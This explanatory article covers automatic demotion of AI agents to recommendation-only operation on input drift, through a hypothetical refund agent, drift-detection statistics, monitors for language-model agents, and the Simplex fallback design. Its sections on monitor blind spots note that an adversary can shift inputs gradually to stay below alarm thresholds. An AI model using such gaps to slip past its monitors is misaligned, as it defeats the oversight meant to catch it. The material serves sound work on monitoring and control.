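# Automatic demotion of AI agents to recommendation-only operation when their inputs drift

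## What it means to take away an AI system's authority to act

Demoting an AI system means taking away its authority to act while keeping it running. The system still reads inputs and produces outputs, but the outputs no longer change anything by themselves. A person or a simpler program makes the decisions. In an automatic demotion, software compares current inputs with those on which the system passed its tests. If they differ by more than a set amount, the software withdraws the system's authority without anyone having to order it at the time.

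The reason to take away a system's authority to act is that a good test result covers only the kinds of cases in the test. An operator who relies on that result to let the system act is assuming that future cases will be similar. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes control over an agent as depending both on what its users authorise at the start and on whether that authorisation expires or is reviewed when the agent enters a new context. Automatic demotion is one way to make the authorisation expire when the system's inputs drift.

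A hypothetical online clothes shop uses an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out actions through other software, to decide refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message, the photographs, the order and the courier's delivery record, then issues or refuses the refund. Before launch, the shop tested it on 5,000 past claims, and its decisions matched those of senior clerks often enough that the shop let it decide alone. In the spring, the shop starts selling refurbished phones. Within a month, a third of all claims concern weak batteries and locked accounts, which none of the test claims did. The agent keeps deciding as quickly and fluently as before, but nobody knows whether its decisions on the new claims are good.

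### The five parts of a demotion scheme

To demote this agent automatically, the shop needs a monitor, a switch, a fallback, a log and a restoration rule.

The monitor compares this month's claims with a baseline, here the 5,000 test claims. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any type of measurement of a working system as monitoring. In a demotion scheme, the monitor must also decide whether to raise an alarm, which a dashboard that someone checks once a week does not do.

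When an alarm goes off in the shop, the switch removes the agent's permission to call the payment system. This is safer than telling the agent to stop paying, because an agent can misread an instruction. Revocation can still leave some access in place. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* recounts how Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from GitHub code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. Keys and internal packages from more than 20,000 repositories stayed retrievable. That case involved access to read rather than authority to act, but the refund scheme would have the same problem if the agent could still give out money another way, such as through store credit.

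The fallback is whatever decides claims in the agent's place: clerks, a simple rule (pay every claim under €20 and queue the rest), or a halt to all refunds. The shop had twelve claims clerks before the agent arrived and has three now, so the clerks may no longer be a usable fallback. *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook for NIST's AI risk framework, tells organisations to set up processes for considering non-automated methods. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also calls for testing the fallback. It describes a design in which fast scripts take over routine work from a slower reasoning agent, and no script gets any traffic until a probe has confirmed that the path it falls back to still runs with its fixed versions of model, prompt and tools. The last fallback in that design is an AI agent rather than a person, but the same rule can be applied to the clerks easily enough.

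The log records each claim, the agent's output, the decision that took effect and who made it. Keeping it may be harder than it sounds, since Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the open problems of monitoring. The shop could easily run into this problem, because the model's supplier has the agent's output, a bank has the payment record and the clerk's decision is in the shop's own database, perhaps with no common claim number.

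The last element is the restoration rule, which sets when authority returns and who must approve it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system in which authority is harder to regain than to lose. The system rolls a skill back without human approval, but returning it to the higher tier requires a new, recorded human authorisation and fresh evidence that the rate of human corrections has fallen over recent windows of work and is below a ceiling. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for detecting drift in groups of agents, likewise requires a quarantined agent to pass a full validation before reinstatement.

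This asymmetry assumes that stepping down is the safe direction. That is mostly right for the refund agent, since a needless demotion wastes clerks' hours, while a premature restoration sends money to the wrong people. But the safety of stepping down depends on the fallback. With three clerks and four thousand claims a week, demotion makes honest customers wait for months, so a false demotion, one that happens when the agent would have gone on performing acceptably, does real harm. *Recursive Governance* tries to limit the damage with a graded response. A drift score up to one and a half times the threshold only puts the agent under review, and higher scores lead to quarantine.

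### What a demoted agent can still do

The switch can leave the refund agent in several different positions.

| Position | Who sees the agent's output | Who acts | What the shop can later prove from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The clerk, before deciding | The agent, once the clerk accepts | Which proposals the clerks accepted or rejected, and how fast |
| Visible advice | The clerk, before or while deciding | The clerk | How often the clerks followed the advice |
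| Shadow operation | Nobody who decides claims | The clerk or a simple rule | How often the agent's answer matched decisions made without it |
| Full stop | Nobody, since there is none | The clerk or a simple rule | What the fallback did, and nothing about the agent |

A full stop is not strictly a demotion, because the agent no longer runs. NIST's risk framework covers both demotion and stopping. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that depart from their intended use, as quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Stopping is simple, but while the agent is off, the shop can't learn how it would have handled the phone claims unless somebody keeps the claims and runs them through the agent afterwards.

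An approval gate and visible advice look much the same to the clerk but differ in permissions. At a gate, the agent keeps its connection to the payment system and the clerk's click releases the payment, whereas under visible advice the clerk has to enter the decision. Both count as recommendation-only operation, since nothing takes effect until a person acts. The gate is quicker, but that speed makes approvals poor evidence of the agent's accuracy. If clerks accept 97 of every 100 proposals, either the agent is right nearly all the time or the clerks have stopped reading. Weber and Taneja concede this about the Digital Apprentice, where few corrections count in favour of promotion, and they recommend planting check cases among the real ones. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, they also measure reviewers' time per decision, rejection rate and how often anyone opens the evidence. Their system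 stops admitting new scripts unattended if approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and a quarter passes without a rejection.

The agent's advice also affects the clerk's own judgement. Someone who has just read "refuse, photograph does not match the order" looks at the photograph differently. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, warns that advisory agents can "anchor judgment" even though people carry out the decisions. It cites no experiment, but the mechanism is plausible. The effect matters more than usual here because visible advice leaves the agent with influence when its operator has least reason to trust it.

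Shadow operation also removes the agent's influence. As long as nobody who decides claims looks at the log, the decisions are the same as they would be without the agent. This makes agreement between the agent and the clerks more informative. If the clerks can see the agent's advice and agree with it on 900 of 1,000 phone claims, that figure reflects both how good the agent is and how persuasive it is. In shadow operation the clerks reach their answers separately, so the agent can't persuade them, though agreement still doesn't show that the answers are correct, because the clerks are new to phones as well. The drawback is that the three overworked clerks get no help, even on the shirts and shoes that the agent presumably still handles well.

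Weber and Taneja use "shadow" to mean that two paths run and only the established one's output takes effect. That is enough when both paths are software, but not when the fallback is a clerk, because an output that takes no effect is still advice if it appears on the clerk's screen.

### Input drift, and what people mistake for it

Input drift is a change in the distribution of inputs from the one on which the operator tested the system. Let $P_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the share of claims of kind $x$ among the 5,000 test claims, and let $P_{\text{now}}(x)$ be the share of such claims today. Inputs have drifted when $P_{\text{now}}$ differs from $P_{\text{test}}$. The phones are an example, because many claims are now of a kind that was absent from the test, even though the correct answer to any given claim may not have changed.

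That definition doesn't involve errors, and an agent can decide unfamiliar claims well. In a small pilot of the Digital Apprentice, Weber and Taneja moved incoming requests to a new topic area, and the mean quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930 out of 1, although the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. The pilot used 40 prompts, a language model as judge and no significance test, so its results illustrate the point but don't establish it. An alarm about inputs is still a reason to doubt the agent's decisions, though a weaker one than evidence that they are wrong.

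A broken sensor or data feed can look identical to drift. For example, if the courier changes its date format, delivery dates might reach the agent blank. The agent would then treat every parcel as lost and pay every claim of non-delivery, even though the customers and their claims had not changed. An input monitor would correctly raise an alarm, but the remedy is to repair the feed, and retesting the agent on new claims would not help.

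The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, parliament might extend the return period from 14 days to 30. The claims look the same as before, but refusing one made on day 20, which was correct last month, is now wrong. In symbols, $P(x)$ stays the same while $P(y \mid x)$ changes, where $y$ is the correct answer to claim $x$. Machine-learning researchers usually call this concept drift. A monitor that compares inputs with a baseline cannot detect it. The shop finds out from appeals, or from clerks who decide a sample of claims again.

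The agent itself can also change. If it keeps notes on past disputes, months of angry customers may make it more likely to pay a claim it would once have refused, even though the law is the same. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* calls this accumulated behavioural drift. In its incidents with less autonomous agents, the drift most often came from what the agent had retained from earlier exchanges, and it showed only when someone compared the agent's behaviour with what was intended. The shop could make that comparison by replaying old claims, but a single replay would be weak evidence because an agent's answers can vary without drift. Weber and Taneja asked several agents the same 42 database questions three times each. Although nothing had drifted, between 38% and 74% of the questions got inconsistent answers, depending on the model.

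So a monitor that checks only inputs would catch the phones and the blank dates but miss the new law and the tilted notes. Established usage does little to distinguish these cases. NIST uses "drift" for any shift in a system's performance or trustworthiness after deployment, which covers all of them, and Rao and colleagues describe the field's common terminology as nascent, so a product that advertises drift detection might detect any of them.

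One answer is to monitor more than one signal. The Digital Apprentice demotes a skill if the agent's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs passes a limit or if people correct its outputs too often. A rising correction rate would reveal the new return period within days, provided someone still reviews the refusals. The system then chooses a remedy according to the cause, though none of its remedies would fix the courier's feed. If the professional's method has changed, the system collects new examples. If the agent has got worse, the system rolls it back and increases review. If the scoring criteria have shifted, the system revises them and rescores the old record.

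### Gartner's four levels and its forecast

Companies are now advised to rank agents by what they may do, and perhaps this is already ordinary corporate practice. In May 2026 Gartner published a four-level scale. At "observe", an agent has read-only access and only the user who asked sees the output; the refund agent might summarise a claim file. At "advise", it drafts a decision and a person carries it out by hand. At "act with approval", it can pay only after a person explicitly approves each action. At "act autonomously", it pays within set limits, while people review exceptions, logs and totals.

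Moving the refund agent down one level from the top would put it behind an approval gate, and moving it down two would limit it to giving visible advice. No level matches shadow operation. "Observe" has the closest name, but somebody still reads the output at that level.

The scale came with an analyst firm's forecast that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous AI agents because of governance gaps that they identify only after incidents in production. The announcement gives no data or method behind the figure. The 40% refers to enterprises, not agents, as Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) points out, so a company that demotes one agent out of several hundred would count. The Brazilian magazine also distinguishes this forecast from Gartner's 2025 forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects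 by the end of 2027, for reasons that included high costs.

The prediction also does not concern automatic demotion. Gartner analyst Shiva Varma told the trade publication CIO Dive that many teams discover in production that a tool can do things it shouldn't. In the shop, a manager might learn from a complaint that the refund agent can also change delivery addresses, and remove that permission the same afternoon. The claims that week might show no drift from the test set. Gartner does recommend an automatic response for agents at the top level, but it is a circuit breaker that halts the agent completely when it violates a threshold, rather than limiting it to recommendations.

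We therefore learn very little from knowing only that a company demoted an agent. We also need to know what triggered the change, because unfamiliar inputs, a dead sensor and a manager's hasty decision call for different repairs. Other important details are what took over, whether anyone had tried it recently, and whether the people in charge saw the demoted system's proposals, its advice or nothing while it kept running. The agent may also have regained its authority, either because someone weighed evidence and signed for it or because the alarm stopped.

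## How a monitor detects that inputs have drifted

A drift monitor has to distinguish real change from ordinary variation while the data are still arriving. At the online clothes shop, the mix of claims varies from day to day even without drift. If the monitor raises an alarm on every unusual day, the shop keeps demoting its refund agent unnecessarily. But if it waits until the change is unmistakable, the agent decides thousands of unfamiliar claims in the meantime. The time from the start of the drift to the alarm is called the detection delay. With any given method, the shop can shorten this delay only by accepting more false alarms.

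Before comparing inputs, monitors usually reduce each one to a category or a number, such as the type of document attached to a claim, the amount claimed, or the distance between the claim's text and the nearest test claim. Some developers have to work from such summaries because they aren't allowed to read users' queries. For these cases, *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes the traffic through a taxonomy of query features. A monitor can't detect changes in anything the summary leaves out, however good its statistical methods are.

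### Comparing a window with the baseline

The most direct method takes a block of recent inputs, a window, and compares it with the baseline. Suppose the shop has grown to 1,000 claims a day, and 5% of the test claims came with a document of an unfamiliar type, meaning anything other than a receipt, a photograph or a courier record. If $\hat p$ is the share of such claims among the last $n$ and $p_0$ is their share in the baseline, the monitor computes

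$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of chance variation. On a day with 80 unfamiliar documents instead of the usual 50, $z$ is about 4.4, which chance almost never produces. With a window of only 100 claims, the same rise from 5% to 8% gives a $z$ of 1.4, which often happens by chance. A longer window would let the monitor detect smaller changes but takes longer to fill with new claims.

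*Recursive Governance* names two other window tests as standard. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which suits numbers such as the amount claimed, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, $\max_x |F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x)|$. The Population Stability Index sorts inputs into bins and computes $\sum_i (q_i - b_i)\ln(q_i/b_i)$, where $q_i$ and $b_i$ are the recent and baseline shares in bin $i$. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means no change worth acting on. The rise from 5% to 8% gives 0.015, so a shop that relied on the index would ignore a change that $z$ reveals on the first day, because the index measures the size of a change without accounting for the number of claims behind it.

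A window test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed, so a monitor that runs one test a day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within a month. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated testing on data that never changed. A standard bound with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when they computed it once, but soon exceeded it when they recomputed it as data came in. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a rolling $z$-test, which it calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of undrifted streams in one dataset and 67% in another. Those streams tracked whether a language model that grades other systems had changed its standards, not whether an agent's inputs had drifted, but repeated testing causes the same problem in both cases.

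Dividing the permitted error rate among all the tests restores the guarantee, but makes each test less likely to detect real drift. Another remedy is to raise an alarm only if the difference persists. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026), a design for agents that run mobile networks, requires a significant difference to last through a monitoring window. It leaves the test, threshold and window length to a later deployment study, though these largely determine how often the alarm would be wrong.

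### CUSUM: accumulating evidence claim by claim

A window test discards whatever falls outside the window. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. After each observation $x_n$ the monitor updates

$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\}, \qquad \ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}, \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the probability of the observation before the change and $f_1(x)$ its probability afterwards. The alarm goes off when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the average step is negative before the change and positive after it. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that later evidence would first have to make good.

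After the change, the average step equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ between the two distributions, which measures how different they are. When the threshold $b$ is high, the detection delay is therefore roughly $b/D$.

CUSUM guarantees an average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm, of at least $e^b$. If nothing has changed, the product of the ratios $f_1/f_0$ from any given claim onward has at most a one in 100,000 chance of ever reaching 100,000. CUSUM with $b = \ln(100{,}000)$ raises an alarm as soon as the product from any starting point reaches that level, so a false alarm takes at least 100,000 claims on average. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory, in 1971, of the trade-off between false alarms and delay. His standard was to make the worst-case mean delay as short as possible while keeping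 the average run length above a fixed minimum. By that standard, CUSUM is close to optimal if the operator knows $f_0$ and $f_1$.

For the refund agent, suppose the share of unfamiliar documents is 5% under $f_0$ and 8% under $f_1$. An unfamiliar claim adds $\ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470$ to the total, and any other claim adds $\ln(0.92/0.95) = -0.032$. Before the change, the average step is $0.05 \times 0.470 - 0.95 \times 0.032$, or about $-0.0070$. After the share rises to 8%, the average step is $0.08 \times 0.470 - 0.92 \times 0.032$, or about $+0.0081$. Dividing each threshold by 0.0081 gives the delay. The last column is based on an assumed error rate of 20% on unfamiliar claims.

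| Threshold | Mean time between false alarms | Approximate delay | Errors on unfamiliar claims before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln(100{,}000) = 11.5$ | At least 100,000 claims (100 days) | 1,425 claims | 23 |
| $\ln(10{,}000) = 9.2$ | At least 10,000 claims (10 days) | 1,140 claims | 18 |

The lower threshold triggers the alarm 285 claims (about seven hours) earlier and prevents about five errors, but it reduces the guaranteed time between false alarms from 100 days to ten. Of the 23 errors in the first row, the agent would have made about 14 even if the share had stayed at 5%, so the drift accounts for about nine.

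A false alarm would leave more than 700 claims a day undecided until someone restored the agent's authority. At five minutes a claim, demotion creates about 83 hours of human work a day, and the shop's three clerks can supply 24. Unless a single wrong refund is very costly, avoiding five errors doesn't justify a guarantee against false alarms that is ten times weaker.

The guaranteed run length is only a minimum, and the true mean for this stream is much longer. Neighbouring starting points share nearly all their evidence, so they don't give the monitor independent chances to raise a false alarm. By a rough calculation, the true mean run length at the higher threshold is more than ten million claims. The shop could simulate undrifted claims and pick a lower threshold that still gave it the 100 days it wanted.

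That margin depends on the 5% being right. If the normal share is really above about 6.4%, the average step is positive even without drift, and the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm. The 8% is a guess too, but an error in it matters less. If a third of all claims were unfamiliar, as after the launch of the refurbished phones, the monitor would raise its alarm after about 85 claims. A rise from 5% to 6% would leave the average step negative, so the monitor would probably take a very long time to detect it.

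An operator with examples of the change can train a model to estimate the step instead of guessing it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does this to find the point within a single answer where a language model starts to make things up. At the same false-alarm rate, its learned CUSUM was 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments) late, compared with 31 for a simpler method, counting only detected cases. The shop has no such examples for a document it has never seen.

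### Betting against the baseline

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticizes CUSUM for relying on strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, since in practice people usually don't know what the change will look like. Instead of specifying both distributions, conformal test martingales rank observations by how unusual they are and bet against the ranks being random.

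The monitor gives each claim a strangeness score $s$, such as its distance from the nearest training claim. It then ranks the newest score among all those so far:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i: s_i > s_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i: s_i = s_n\}}{n},$$

where $i$ runs from 1 to $n$ and $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small $p_n$ means that few claims were as strange as this one. If nothing has changed, the $p$-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

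An imaginary gambler with a starting capital of 1 bets that they will not. Before each claim, the gambler chooses $\varepsilon$ from $-1$, 0 and 1, and the claim then multiplies the capital by $1 + \varepsilon(p_n - 0.5)$. With $\varepsilon = -1$, a bet on strange claims, $p_n = 0.02$ multiplies the capital by 1.48 and $p_n = 0.9$ multiplies it by 0.6. Over evenly spread $p$-values the average factor is exactly 1, so no strategy can expect a profit while nothing has changed. A process with that property is a martingale. Large winnings are therefore evidence of drift, and a result known as Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone produces them. If $M_n$ is the capital after $n$ claims, then

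$$P(M_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le 1/c.$$

With an alarm at $c = 100$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Retrain or not retrain*, using models trained to predict the quality of white wines. They ran the monitor on 1,000 more whites and then switched to reds. At the threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was a neural network's prediction error, 29 when it was the distance from the nearest training wine, and 720 with the least suitable score. The limit on false alarms holds for any score, but the choice of score can make the delay about 25 times as long.

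The gambler tends to lose money while nothing changes, and has to win it back before an alarm is possible. Vovk and colleagues therefore describe a conformal version of CUSUM, which compares capital with its lowest earlier value. This weakens the guarantee, because the mean time to a false alarm is at least $c$ but a false alarm will eventually come. They also observed that the capital sometimes stopped growing long after the switch to red wine. The monitor ranked each new red against a pool that included the earlier reds, so reds gradually stopped looking strange.

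A fixed baseline prevents that. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) starts from an earlier fixed-baseline method and shows that it detects a shift more slowly after a long quiet period. In one simulation, the method's median delay was 24 observations if the shift came at once and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations. The paper's new version divides the gambler's capital among all possible starting dates and holds each share back until its date, so the share that starts just after the shift has lost nothing before then. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new version needed 51 images to detect the change, while the earlier method needed 245.

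Liu and colleagues also prove that if the operator caps the chance of ever having a false alarm, the detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift. A guarantee on the average run length doesn't force the delay to grow this way. This guarantee probably suits the refund agent better, since the monitor should run for years and someone will reset it after each alarm.

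Conformal guarantees also require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the undrifted data carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that a monitor's scores can depend on one another, especially when the monitored model adapts during use. Claims are not independent either. A snowstorm that delays 300 parcels brings in a cluster of similar claims, and the monitor may raise an alarm over a temporary change.

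### Drift that does no harm

In the worked example, if the agent gets 2% of familiar claims and 20% of unfamiliar ones wrong, its total error rate rises only from 2.9% to 3.4%. Every method described so far would still raise an alarm, given enough claims and a suitable threshold.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing directly for worse performance instead. The operator chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, for example five percentage points of accuracy. From labelled test data, the monitor computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on the model's original error rate. As correct answers come in after deployment, it updates a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the error rate since then, using a kind of bound that stays valid however often one looks at it. The alarm goes off when

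$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

If the true error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most $\delta$, a level the operator sets.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of a ten-point drop in performance. Some distortions did little damage, and only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. People would arguably see shifting as the mildest distortion, so an operator who judged the severity of drift by eye would have got it wrong. In another experiment, on small colour photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently pushed performance past the tolerance.

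The basic version of the test averages errors over the whole deployment, which can hide a recent decline. Suppose the refund agent has an error rate of 2% for 100 days and then 12%. With a tolerance of five points, the average doesn't pass 7% for another 100 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a fresh test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of these tests does. This method has only the weaker run-length guarantee.

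A harder problem is that the test needs correct answers, which the shop gets late or never. If customers take three weeks to appeal, the agent decides 21,000 more claims before the first appeal arrives, compared with 1,425 before the CUSUM alarm. Appeals also miss refunds that should have been refused, because nobody appeals against those. Clerks could decide a random 2% of claims again, which would take 100 minutes a day. But by the time CUSUM raised its alarm, they would have checked about 28 claims, only two of them with unfamiliar documents. In its survey of the field, *The Premise Is the Problem* mentions another approach, which uses a second model to predict the first one's errors. That is useful only if the second model still works on the drifted inputs.

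An input monitor is fast but raises alarms over harmless changes, while a performance monitor avoids those alarms but has to wait for correct answers. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. It runs an ordinary conformal martingale on the inputs alone and a second one on the model's prediction errors, which requires correct answers. When the input martingale detects a shift, WATCH starts reweighting the old calibration data to resemble the new inputs, giving more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become common. Errors that look normal after this correction indicate that the model can handle the shift. The second martingale raises an alarm only if the errors still look abnormal.

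The two martingales together also suggest a cause. If both react, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data. If only the second reacts, the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed, as when parliament extends the return period.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on predictions of medical spending, changing the mix of people after the 500th case without harming the model's performance. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm at slight or moderate brightening, but did when 70% of the images were severely brightened. When the right answers themselves changed, WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change on three datasets, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537, 603 and 803.

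Ordinary conformal martingales were just as quick, though, so the speed doesn't come from the reweighting. The advantage also shrank when both methods had run-length guarantees, and on one dataset it disappeared (156 cases against 154). These delays count cases with known answers, so any wait for those answers adds to them. Early versions of the paper's main theorem omitted a necessary assumption. The current version adds it, and Prinster and colleagues say that the practical claims and experiments are unaffected.

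### Monitors for language models and agents

A customer's letter, unlike wine or digits, has no obvious numbers to track, so the operator must choose what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a narrow measure chosen in advance quickly detects the change the operator expected but may miss others, while a broad measure covers more kinds of change but detects each more slowly.

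This monitor revises its measure before each new text arrives, using the earlier texts to guess what has changed, and the gambler bets on that guess. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance. Because each guess comes before the text that tests it, the monitor can keep its run-length guarantee, but only approximately, since it estimates normal behaviour from a sample. Thirty sample texts were enough in the experiments. When the share of reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, this version detected the change faster than every monitor with a fixed measure.

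The researchers then applied the method to clinical notes that an AI system had drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors again detected the change sooner than the fixed ones. But the update had made the notes more concise, and many of the rheumatologists who used them reported an improvement. If the alarm had triggered automatic demotion, it would have reduced the system's authority just after the system had improved.

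Some kinds of drift are easier to detect than others. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) ran CUSUM on streams of decisions by language models. With the smaller of its two models, the monitor detected a complete change of subject area in 99% of streams, after an average of six items, and new categories of answer in every stream, after an average of seven. When only the proportions of the correct answers changed, it detected nothing. Each input still looked ordinary, and the model was as confident as before. In the shop, this would happen if fraudsters began to send normal-looking claims. The false alarm rate was 7%, although the monitor had been calibrated for 5% or less.

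Thresholds may not carry over from one model to another either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned its rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models in long dialogues. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16 of the drifting dialogues, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable ones. In a separate test, the models' reasoning began to decline at the first turn, leaving no healthy period to use as a baseline. An operator who tests an agent on short conversations and deploys it in long ones could have the same problem.

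Agents also work in several steps, and *Recursive Governance* argues that testing the distribution of their outputs is necessary but insufficient, because an agent can reach the usual outputs through unusual steps. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) has a language model follow the whole task and look for departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence. Its two stronger monitors left at least 95.8% of harmless runs unflagged. That rate is good for choosing which cases a clerk should review, but at 1,000 claims a day it could mean about 40 false flags, far too many if each one triggered a demotion.

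Drift can also start outside the inputs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy as other sources. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model without notice, the incoming claims don't change, so monitoring them won't reveal the replacement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a separate detection problem, in which the customer queries the model at the start and again later to check whether it has changed.

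### Drift that the monitor misses

A monitor whose baseline updates itself can miss a slow change, because the baseline moves with the inputs. Suppose the shop compares each day with the average of the previous 30, and the share of unfamiliar documents rises by 0.05 of a percentage point a day. Each day's share is then about 0.8 points above the average, which is hardly more than the normal daily variation. After 200 days the share has tripled, from 5% to 15%, quite possibly without an alarm. The same failure happened faster in Vovk and colleagues' experiment, where the red wines came to look normal.

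Keeping the original 5,000 test claims as the baseline would reveal the trend but would also trigger an alarm for every new product line and every Christmas. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, compares each run with baselines over two windows of past runs, partly because scores can decay very gradually. For demotion, it seems safest to update the baseline only after someone has tested the agent on the new inputs. Otherwise, the agent's authority gradually extends to claims it hasn't been tested on.

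Harm to a small group barely changes an average. If 1% of customers write in Welsh and the agent's error rate on their claims jumps from 2% to 50%, the overall rate rises by less than half a point. Window tests have a similar limit. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), which studies panels of language models that answer questions together, found that a change in one member's behaviour could be indistinguishable from noise if it filled less than about a tenth of the window. The shop could run a separate monitor for each group of customers, but with ten Welsh claims a day, the Welsh monitor would need weeks to collect a few hundred cases. And if the shop ran 50 such monitors, each with a false alarm every 100 days, it would get a false alarm every two days on average.

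An adversary can exploit both weaknesses by changing the inputs gradually and keeping each step within normal variation. Liu and colleagues' bounds on detection delay offer little protection because they assume one fixed distribution after the shift, and an adversary can keep changing the inputs. Rules about single actions can also miss gradual drift. In *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a simulated agent drifted a long way without using a forbidden tool.

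Even an effective monitor may not raise an alarm before an agent finishes its work. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded work by tool-using agents through a monitor that permanently revokes an agent once the evidence passes a threshold. Of 48 recordings that each covered at most four tasks, 17 ended before any alarm. The paper concludes that short deployments also need access limits and checks while the agent runs. For the refund agent, one such limit would be a daily cap on its total payouts that applies whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm.

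## The Simplex design: switching from a complex controller to a simple one

A drift monitor may collect evidence too slowly to protect a moving machine. A car that takes ten pictures a second would need about five seconds to collect the 51 images that Liu and colleagues' monitor required, and at 20 m/s (72 km/h) it would travel about 100 metres before the alarm. Simplex, a design for control software, checks at every step whether a simple backup controller could still bring the machine to safety. It switches to the backup before that becomes impossible, so it doesn't depend on detecting drift.

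*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces the Simplex design to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. Sha described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

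### Two controllers and a decision module

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify fully and a simple controller that engineers have verified, meaning they have shown it to be safe under stated conditions. A decision module acts as both monitor and switch, passing only one controller's commands to the machine. The simple controller is the fallback. After a switch to the fallback, the complex controller can keep computing, but its commands have no effect. This is shadow operation as long as no operator sees those commands.

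Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, one slow and verified, the other fast and unverified. The system lets the fast program reorder the list but not change its items, then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. This works because checking whether a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

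Commands to a machine are harder to check, since often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks the state a command would leave the machine in. A command goes through, even a poor one, if the machine would remain stable enough for the simple controller to take over.

Neither controller has to use machine learning. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has its own complex flight control software and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Simplex also differs from drift-triggered demotion because it takes control from a neural network when the network gives a dangerous command, whether or not the input is familiar.

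### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the term recoverable region for the states from which the simple controller can guarantee safety. Let $s$ be the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, $a$ the complex controller's proposed command, and $f(s,a)$ the state one time step later. The simple controller's command is $\beta(s)$, and $U$ is the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set for which

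$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \varnothing.$$

The decision module must switch whenever $f(s,a)$ lies outside $R$. If the machine starts inside $R$, every command it executes keeps it there, whichever controller issued it. The machine then never reaches an unsafe state, however badly the complex controller performs.

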